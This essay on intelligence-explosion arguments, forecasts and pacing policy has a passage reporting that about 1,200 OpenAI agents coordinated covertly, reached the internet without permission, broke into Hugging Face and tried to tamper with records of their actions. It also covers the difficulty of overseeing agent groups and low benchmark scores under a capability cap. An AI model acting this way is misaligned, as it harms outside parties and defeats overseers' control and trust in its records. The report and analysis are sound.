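James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas also worked on the experiment behind the article, which Kim, Lai and colleagues report in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026). They propose that reasoning models beat ordinary language models on hard problems because the thinking they write out takes the form of an argument between several voices, a "society of thought".

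Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics and science to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary ones. They compared each reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same family. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count how often the text contained a question followed by an answer, a change of perspective, a conflict between two views or a reconciliation of them. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's.

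The differences were large, even after allowing for the length of the text. The share of problems on which DeepSeek-R1 answered its own questions was 35 percentage points higher than for its ordinary counterpart, and the share on which it changed perspective was 21 points higher. For QwQ-32B, the gaps were 46 and 38 points. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 broke off and flagged that it was using the wrong molecule, while the ordinary model continued to a wrong answer.

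To test whether this behaviour causes better answers, the researchers altered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. One feature was active around words such as "Oh!" that mark surprise in conversation. Strengthening it raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

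Amplifying "Oh!" doubled the model's accuracy, a striking result that doesn't establish that the voices caused the gain. The same change made the model check its answers nearly six more times per problem, and a single careful reasoner checks answers too. Kim and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of the gain came through checking and similar habits, but those habits are hard to separate from a change of voice when the same words mark both. Suppressing the feature also lowered accuracy by only three points, which is surprisingly little if conversation is what makes the model accurate.

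The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle. Over 250 training steps its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent. It also began to question and contradict itself more, although it was rewarded only for correct answers and the right format. Models first trained on example dialogues learned faster than those first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, the Qwen model trained on dialogues reached 38 per cent accuracy, compared with 28 per cent for the one trained on monologues. For another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps. A Qwen model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up, so for Qwen the dialogues sped up learning without raising the final accuracy.

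The experiment used tiny models on simple tasks, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. The difference matters a great deal for Evans and colleagues' forecast, because a mind that argues with itself is still one mind. The experiment is good evidence that self-questioning helps a model reason. But it offers little support for the claim that the next leap must come from institutions and people working alongside agents, because it involved neither.

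### Copies that share mistakes

A society of agents also needs members who make different mistakes. Suppose n copies of a model each estimate some quantity, with errors of the same typical size. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two copies' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging the copies' answers is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

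effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth | 1 million copies are worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many copies a company runs. Copies of one model have had the same training, so ρ could be high, especially where the training data is wrong. Evans and colleagues give no figure for ρ.

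They do want agents to disagree, and suggest giving them roles like those of judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom. They add that defining a role well matters more than who fills it. That is doubtful if one model fills all three, because a role changes what an agent argues for without correcting its false beliefs. Kim and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which models politely agreed with a misleading first claim and passed the error on. Sumner's port of Bun was partly protected from this because its automatic tests didn't depend on any model's opinion.

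The same arithmetic supports their idea of mixed groups. If ρ is 0.2, a thousand copies are equivalent to five independent judges. Adding one outside reviewer who is as accurate as a single copy, but whose errors are unrelated to the copies' errors, raises that to six. Adding another million copies would contribute almost nothing. This is a sound reason to keep people, or other companies' models, in the group even when each is no more accurate than the agents.

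### Plural and fast

A social explosion could still be fast. Institutions took thousands of years to develop partly because people have to be born and taught, whereas software can start another agent in seconds. If Chan and colleagues' estimate is roughly right, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which would be enough to form a society. Good's argument would apply to that society as well as it does to a single machine, because a group that is better at designing AI can design a more capable group.

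A group of agents may also be harder to control than a single mind, because its supervisors have to watch every agent and the communication between them. Before July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on security tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The agents had formed roughly the kind of society that Evans and colleagues describe, though nobody had planned it.

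Evans and colleagues say that power must check power, and they don't claim that many minds are safe. They want institutions in which AI systems and people oversee one another. They write that an intelligence explosion is in a sense "already here". They disagree with Good about what kind of intelligence will explode, and they don't estimate how fast it will happen.

### A list of abilities

They also deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Riemer and Peter (2026) make the same point in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, saying that people and machines aren't climbing one ladder. The writer Kevin Kelly had argued this earlier on his blog, The Technium, complaining that technical people picture intelligence like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and a superintelligence louder still.

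If intelligence is a list of abilities, one system is clearly more intelligent than another only when it is at least as good at everything on the list. By that rule, a calculator and a child can't be ranked. Epoch's index gives each language model a single score, which works because models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others. But the score is a poor guide to how a model compares with a person, because people's strengths follow a different pattern.

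The feedback loop doesn't depend on the ladder, because it requires only that one ability, AI research, keep improving. The fourth premise requires a broader range of abilities. A system that was superhuman at research and mathematics but very bad at running a hospital could help patients only through the people who run hospitals. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could be superhuman in narrow fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

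### Invention, products and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that getting AI into hospitals and other organisations will take most of the time. They set out their view in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. It divides technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage and split diffusion in two:

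| Stage | What develops | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Methods and capabilities | Language models |
| Innovation | Products and applications | An AI code editor |
| Diffusion | Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI |
| Diffusion | Adaptation | Extreme personalisation |

A review on the law site Jotwell applies this to legal work. A better language model is an invention, a research tool that uses it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. According to the reviewer, Narayanan and Kapoor classify most generative AI advances to date as invention.

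Faster invention therefore shortens the whole process less than one might expect. Suppose a technology takes 2 years to invent, 3 to become a usable product and 15 to spread. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, the total falls from 20 years to 18.2. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a society instead of a laboratory. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that AI speeds up only invention. Agents also build products, and a capable agent could help a firm install a product, train the staff and rewrite the procedures. The 15 years would then shrink too, though perhaps not where the delay comes from regulators, liability or customers' trust.

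In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "normal" does not mean predictable. They point out that AI companions and the delusions some people develop with flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised. These examples are a fair warning to forecasters, but they also count somewhat against a slow timetable, because the surprises came within a few years of the first popular chatbots. Individuals can adopt a free app in an evening, much faster than firms can.

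oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attacks the reasoning. She accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. She is right that the one doesn't follow from the other. A slow start is what both sides predict, so the adoption record to date can't decide between them. It can only show how far adoption has got.

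### What firms have done so far

In US Census surveys, 18 per cent of firms were using AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. At that pace, half would be using it by early 2031. In these figures, a bakery that uses AI to draft one advertisement counts the same as a bank that uses it to automate its back office.

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* says AI's effect on a whole economy is the product of three things: how widely people adopt it, how intensively they use it and how much it improves their work. If firms doing 22 per cent of the work use AI for a tenth of their hours, and those hours become 30 per cent more productive, national output rises by about 0.7 per cent. Only the first of those numbers has any basis in the surveys, but the calculation shows how a tool can be very useful to the people who have it and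 barely visible in the national accounts. The effect could also grow quickly, since doubling all three numbers would make it eight times as large.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to look for a singularity in those accounts. He defined an economic singularity as a large and lasting break in growth, driven by machines that replace labour. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists six indicators from his 2021 paper, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, a rising ratio of capital to output, and a growing share of information technology in capital.

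The most basic indicator is whether machines can readily replace workers. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, which also determines whether more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose capital earns a third of all income, and the stock of machines grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, output rises 16-fold and capital's share rises to 83 per cent, and the number of workers no longer limits growth. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by only half and capital's share drops below 1 per cent, because workers have become the scarce input. A rising capital share is therefore an early sign of a singularity, and a falling share is evidence against one.

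According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, or not before 2100, because productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches and it had been slowing. The evidence predates today's agents. Putting the date that far off also assumes that slow trends will continue, while the singularity hypothesis is that they will break.

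Stanford's lab now repeats the exercise. It uses fixed rules to judge whether each indicator shows signs of a take-off and how strong they are, and it records the results over time. The lab cautions that its indicators are consistent with explosive growth driven by AI but don't prove that it is coming. A boom in data-centre construction, for instance, would raise the ratio of capital to output even if the investment never paid off.

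Productivity is the most disputed indicator. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports that the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, believes the United States has entered a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025. In his theory, firms first spend money and time reorganising around a new technology and see the gains later, so productivity follows a J-shaped curve.

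In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the think tank CSIS reports that falling hours led the recent growth in US productivity, as they did during the 2009 recession. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it can rise because people produce more or because they work fewer hours. Between 1987 and 1995, as personal computers spread, US output grew by about 3 per cent a year and productivity by about 1.5 per cent, which implies that hours also grew by roughly 1.5 per cent. The Economist adds that lower immigration has removed many workers from less productive industries, which raises the average. It also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that puts underlying gains close to zero after excluding the effect of investment.

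There is little evidence that AI has raised national productivity. Brynjolfsson may still be right, since a J-curve predicts weak figures early on, but that also makes his theory hard to refute for now. National accounts are a reasonable test of the fourth premise but a poor test of the third, because an intelligence explosion inside two or three laboratories could continue for months before it affected national figures.

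### Harms that don't wait for customers

Slow adoption protects people from only some kinds of change. A hospital has to choose an AI system before it can benefit from one, but Hugging Face had not chosen to have OpenAI's agents inside its systems. An attacker needs only one working copy, while thousands of separate organisations each have to install the repair, which spreads at the usual speed of adoption.

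Chan and colleagues add that the order of inventions matters, because a model that can help design a pathogen might arrive before the safeguards against its misuse. They also worry that a government or company could turn a temporary lead into lasting power, which again wouldn't require the public to adopt anything.

So far, misuse has caused less harm than this reasoning suggests. The number of software flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly than the number discovered, and manipulated elections haven't materialised. Criminals and governments have to find a use for a new tool, test it and train people, so misuse also takes time to spread. But one early adopter is enough to cause a disaster, and national averages don't rule that out. The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore strongest for rare, severe harms and weak for everyday ones.

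### Smith's case against the question

The economist Noah Smith fears such a harm. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, he sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within two decades by designing viruses. Even so, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published in November, he argues that whether there will be an explosion matters less than those debating it suggest.

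One of his reasons is that people could do little about it. If AI sets off an explosion once it reaches some level of ability, halving the pace of progress only delays the date, say from 2032 to 2037. He thinks governments might slow progress but never stop it completely, and that safety research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began.

His other reason is that steady progress is already dramatic. In three years AI went from failing at addition to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. Smith wrote in his introduction to Naam's September essay that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happens.

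The second reason is stronger, and it agrees with Ord's point that a tenfold speed-up would overwhelm people even without runaway progress. The first is weaker because extra time matters. Smith calls a few more years unimportant, but in the introduction to Fist and Khan's essay he acknowledges that slower progress could allow time to improve security around biology laboratories. If society adapts at a roughly fixed speed, it can adapt a lot in five years. The question also matters for planning, because a government that expects steady progress can correct its mistakes as it goes, while one that expects an intelligence explosion has to prepare beforehand.

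Smith is less sure what this means for the economy. In an earlier essay on his blog, Noahpinion, he observed that AI capabilities had risen sharply while people still drove to work, sat at a computer and collected a paycheck. In November he offered a possible explanation. Firms in an industry adopt a technology when it becomes useful enough to pay for itself. Productivity in that industry then grows very rapidly for a short time, as studies of electrification and of computer-controlled machines have found. He calls these episodes "little local Singularities".

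Whether these changes would feel like one big singularity depends on their timing. Suppose AI raises output by 20 per cent in every industry that adopts it. If industries reach that point gradually over 30 years, the economy gains about 0.6 per cent a year, which is welcome but normal. Electric motors and computers had to be adapted to one kind of work at a time. But a general-purpose agent might become good enough for most office work at about the same time. If all industries reached that point within five years, the gain would be 3.7 per cent a year.

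## When forecasters expect it

Whether AI transforms most industries within five years or over thirty depends partly on when it becomes good enough to do their work. Forecasts of this turning point made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

### Which event?

Several of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, that wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of an intelligence explosion. The group forecasts a series of milestones, starting with the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A survey by OpenAI gives a rough idea of how far off that is. To keep their coding agents for three months, researchers there would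 trade a median of 40 per cent of their team's headcount, compared with all of the engineers for an Automated Coder.

The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can take over AI research, including choosing which experiments to run. The milestone after that is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Other forecasters predict different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong prediction records) about AGI, which it defines as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks when one system will pass a fixed list of tests. Three more forecasts appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), *Responding to objections to recursive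 self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

| Event | Meaning | Forecast | Condition | Stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Coder | A company would give up its software engineers before its coding AI | Kokotajlo: median mid-2028. Eli Lifland: median mid-2030 | – | April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can take over AI research | AI Futures Project: likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
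| TED-AI | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project: 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Intelligence explosion | It produces AI more competent than any human expert | Ege Erdil: about 20 per cent before 2029. Kokotajlo: over 50 per cent | Kokotajlo assumes AI companies don't slow down much | 27 November 2026 |
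| Superintelligence | AI is much better than people at almost everything | Paul Christiano: about 1 in 3 within a year | Development doesn't slow | 16 November 2026 |
| Superintelligence | – | Patel: by 2030 | – | 24 November 2026 |
| Full automation | Presumably of all work | Erdil: median 2040 | – | 27 November 2026 |
| "Weakly general" AI | One system passes several tests, including a Turing test and an old video game | Metaculus: August 2028 | – | July 2026 |
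| General AI | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Metaculus: October 2032 | – | July 2026 |
| AGI | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts: median 2050. Superforecasters: median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 | Survey of April and May 2026 |
| Singularity | People merge with machine intelligence | Kurzweil: 2045 | – | 2005 |

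Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement among forecasters. TED-AI and the institute's AGI are similar events, but the AI Futures Project thinks TED-AI could well arrive before 2028, while the median expert on the panel expects AGI in 2050, more than twenty years later.

The panel's date of 2050 also makes AGI look closer than the panel's forecasts imply, because it assumes that AGI will exist before 2100. On that assumption, AGI is as likely to arrive by 2050 as after it, but the median expert gave the assumption an 80 per cent chance of being true. If we treat the panel as one person, the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, and the date by which AGI is more likely than not would be later than 2050.

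In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi lists other things people mean by AI "timelines", including the time until AI changes the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. One person could give very different dates for each without contradicting themselves.

### Revisions after METR's study

Some forecasts moved years earlier after METR found in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had put the chance of trends speeding up that much at only about 4 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

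A doubled pace doesn't by itself justify Lifland's new date. If the earlier median was mid-2030, it was about three and a half years away. Doubling the pace cuts that to 21 months and gives August 2028, so a date in 2027 also requires the pace to keep rising. Toby Ord's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speed-up gives spring 2029 by the same calculation.

Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than just a possibility. He also thinks many of them should have changed their forecasts sooner, because the companies had been describing similar progress for months. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to an earlier post by Zvi.

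The new forecasts respond largely to one study, so together they add much less information than the same number of separate studies would. Anthropic also removed much of that study's evidence before publication. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the forecasters as a small world in which people's warnings have become much more urgent within weeks. It adds that most people in this community still expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

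### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a trend. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, did this with Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

Curves that fit his data equally well give very different forecasts. Claude led about 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 51 per cent in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through them, on which the odds rise by the same factor every six months, reaches 92 per cent. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the last few jobs are much harder than the rest.

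Time horizons have the same problem, and forecasters also have to guess what horizon full automation requires. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, agents that can now do a week's work would be able to do a year's work by about summer 2028. At the slower rate for the whole period since 2019, they would get there around the end of 2029. If automating research requires a ten-year horizon, those dates become 2029 and 2031.

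Naam thinks this is the wrong trend to extrapolate. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. That comparison covers only a few months at one company, though Naam also uses data from Google. But it is hard to dismiss, because people are trying to predict when AI will automate this kind of research.

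### Modelling growth

A growth model is meant to explain the trend, so its forecast can depart from the trend when conditions change. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need. Its model also accounts for how AI helps research along the way.

Forecasts depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a milestone would take six years to reach at the old pace. It would take five years if AI made research 1.2 times as fast, and three if AI doubled the pace. If the pace started at double the old one and then doubled every year, the milestone would take about 19 months.

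The dates such a model produces depend heavily on its assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. If METR is right about how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, this revision made one of the better assumptions in the group's original forecast less accurate.

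Changing a model's settings can also change its headline dates without any new evidence. The Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reported the December model's central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The online model first used Lifland's settings by default. In January, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that it now used Kokotajlo's, to reduce confusion. At that time, Lifland's median for an automated coder was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

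By April both medians had moved more than a year earlier, partly because METR had introduced a new set of tasks, as *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* explains. In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. The group's forecasts have moved later and then earlier within a year, which is a sign of great uncertainty but not necessarily of bad forecasting. A forecaster whose dates always moved in the same direction would be making a predictable error, which readers could correct for in advance.

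### Asking researchers

The results of expert surveys depend heavily on who agrees to answer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

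The researchers found seven participants by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and the other ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

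Participants largely agreed about the next few years. Seventeen described AI moving from helping with programming to working more independently and eventually doing research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

Interviewed researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce a truly groundbreaking idea, partly because even people can't recognise such ideas in advance. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

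Participants also disagreed about whether outsiders would see it happen. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. If the larger group is right, outside forecasters will be working from old information once those models exist.

Each side had an explanation for the other's views. People at the companies said they had watched one objection after another fail. Sceptics replied that believers tend to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. An academic who raises the subject risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". All of this may be true, so where someone works is a poor guide to whether they are right.

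The interviews are useful for the arguments they record, but their percentages can't be generalized. About six in seven of the people invited did not take part, and many participants were found by searching for people already working on the subject.

Some of the milestones forecasters named have since arrived or come close. One company researcher suggested watching for a 40-hour time horizon, and METR now puts the best models at about a working week. A professor wanted to see 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, and Claude has since produced a million lines for Bun with 19 known faults. People still direct the research, so both milestones were easier to reach than the event they were meant to signal.

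Larger surveys have a different weakness. Small changes in wording can move their forecasts by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts put two versions of the question to samples drawn from 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of fully automating every occupation at 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be much closer.

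### Combining bets

Metaculus combines the forecasts of about 1,900 people for its general AI question. Forecasters can revise their answers at any time, and the site scores them once the outcome is known. Combining many forecasts cancels out individual mistakes, but not those that everyone shares. The result also depends on how the question defines general AI. The criteria include assembling a model car, so a system that couldn't do this wouldn't qualify, even if it could automate AI research.

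Real-money prediction markets have additional problems over long periods. Suppose a contract pays $1 in six years if AGI has arrived. At 5 per cent interest, someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent should pay only about 37 cents, so the price understates the probability. Nobody can expect to collect on a bet that AI will destroy civilisation, so market prices are also nearly useless for estimating the chance of the most extreme outcomes.

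### The record

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast has not yet failed. Kurzweil predicts a singularity by 2045.

Kokotajlo has a better record on details. In 2021, before the public had heard of ChatGPT, he wrote an essay describing the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews that essay. He was right about much of the general course of events, but he expected American limits on chip exports about two years later than they came, and he predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came. The reviewer helped write *AI 2027*. Also, people remember the 2021 essay because it turned out well, while many other forecasts from that year have been forgotten.

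*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which coding agents start an intelligence explosion in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but such a detailed scenario was always unlikely to happen as written. In February 2026 the group judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as expected, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

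In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took an earlier delay in the forecast as proof that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. This overstated the evidence, because moving a forecaster's median from 2027 to 2030 makes AGI in 2027 less likely but doesn't rule it out. The same forecasters have now moved their estimates earlier again.

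Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, and that deadline is close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the forecast about a 6 per cent chance of coming true, but credited the company for making a prediction at all. The forecast looks likely to fail, since people still supervise the research that Claude leads.

Cautious forecasters have tended to expect test scores to rise too slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Bolder forecasters have tended to expect too much to follow from higher scores. These errors are a reason to distrust both the panel's forecast of 2050 and confident predictions of superintelligence next year.

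### Twenty per cent or fifty

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more chips or new data from the outside world. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely, and put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years. Patel summarises this as about 20 per cent before 2029, which covers only two years. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow.

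Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree about automation and still reach these numbers. If both gave automated AI research before 2029 a 75 per cent chance, Kokotajlo would need to think an explosion at least 67 per cent likely to follow, and Erdil about 27 per cent. The evidence on diminishing returns and compute for experiments is too weak to rule out either figure.

Erdil's view has also changed a lot. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil discussed AGI as about three decades away. Now even Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, sees a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion within a few years.

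A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, and 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1. A forecaster should therefore move from 20 to 50 per cent after seeing evidence that is four times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if it isn't. A clear result on whether compute limits research could easily be that strong. Nobody has measured the relevant factors precisely enough to treat the difference between 20 and 50 per cent as well established.

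The outcome will give only limited evidence of who was the better forecaster. If there is no explosion by 2029, someone who trusts Erdil and Kokotajlo equally now should be only 62 per cent confident that Erdil's 20 per cent was the better estimate. If there is one, they should be 71 per cent confident that Kokotajlo's 50 per cent was better. Their predictions for 2027 can be checked sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

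For many decisions, the difference matters less than it seems. Two doctors who put a patient's chance of a serious illness at 20 per cent and 50 per cent will both order tests, though they may disagree about whether to operate. Similarly, Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a workable plan for superintelligence, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

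## How singularity talk shapes policy

Erdil and Kokotajlo both want a plan for superintelligence, but a government has to decide what the danger is before it can write one. A government that fears AI will improve too fast to control will look for ways to slow the research, while one that fears China will get there first will try to speed it up. The policy debate of 2026 includes at least four competing framings.

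| Framing | The problem | Measures it favours | What it risks missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runaway progress | AI improves itself faster than people can oversee it | Reports from inside AI companies, resident inspectors, limits on pace | Everyday harms, and abuse of the power to slow companies down |
| A race for superintelligence | A rival country gets there first | Fast building, light rules, self-policing | Loss of control over the winner's own system |
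| A society of agents | Billions of agents interact with nothing to check them | AI auditors, separated powers, fixed roles | Checkers that share the faults of what they check |
| A normal technology | Particular uses hurt people, and institutions adapt slowly | Resilience, rules for each sector | A rare disaster, or a change that takes only months |

The same person can act on more than one of these. For example, Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, then on 29 September signed a White House accord that does not set a pace.

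### Runaway progress

Chan and colleagues make the most detailed proposals for handling an intelligence explosion. They want governments to prepare before one starts, because once it does, progress would be too fast for normal policymaking.

Their first priority is to make AI companies' internal work visible to outsiders. Companies use their best models internally before anyone else sees them, so most of the evidence stays inside the company. Governments could require each company to report how it divides research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running agents. Economists need those figures to estimate whether the feedback can sustain itself. Governments could also require companies to report what share of research AI does, how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and any incidents involving internal models. Outside evaluators could test a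 model before staff start using it, or work permanently inside the company, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants.

The second priority is the power to steer and constrain AI. A government could let a company continue automated research only if it monitors that research properly, or could limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Data-centre operators could prepare to pause particular research jobs, and companies could run some tests on networks with no outside connection. Governments could also use prizes, tax breaks and grants of compute to direct AI towards safety research or neglected diseases.

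A limit on capabilities would be the hardest of these to write because it needs an agreed measure. Epoch's public index and Anthropic's internal one use different scales and show different trends over the past year. Companies now compete for high scores, but under a cap they would have a reason to score low. A regulator would then need to know whether a low score reflected a model's real ability or its developer had held it back.

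The third priority is adaptation. Chan and colleagues want emergency plans for mass job losses or a loss of control, better medical defences against engineered diseases, and safeguards to keep governments' own AI within the law. They also want citizens and civil society to have AI that can detect and contest unlawful uses. Most of this would be worth doing even if progress stayed steady, so it is the easiest part to defend.

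### Amodei's three steps

The word "pace" had entered the debate by July, when the letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

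A company can take only the first step alone. The second, an agreement among competitors to slow down, may break antitrust law, so it probably needs a government's help.

METR's autumn study of Anthropic shows how much outside evaluators can learn, but Anthropic cut most of METR's strongest evidence from the public report. If evaluators also reported to a regulator, they would avoid part of this problem without publishing trade secrets.

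### Whether pacing protects incumbents

One objection to pacing is that it benefits the companies asking for it. Inspectors, isolated networks and compliance staff cost roughly the same whatever a company earns. A $20 million bill is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but half of revenue for a start-up with $40 million. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours.

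The charge that AI rules favor the leading companies holds for some rules but not others. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest reporting and auditing mainly to companies at the frontier of AI research ability, or above a set level, so a start-up below that level would avoid those requirements. Limiting only the leaders' pace would even help their rivals. If a follower is six months behind and the leader has to halve its pace, the follower catches up in a year. A limit that halved everyone's pace would instead double the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position, from six months to a year.

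A company that slows down may be overtaken by a less careful one. A threshold based on capability partly solves this problem, because the follower meets the same limit when it reaches the same level, but only if the limit applies in the follower's country. Pacing therefore requires an international agreement, or at least a leading company far enough ahead to give up some of its lead for safety.

### A race for superintelligence

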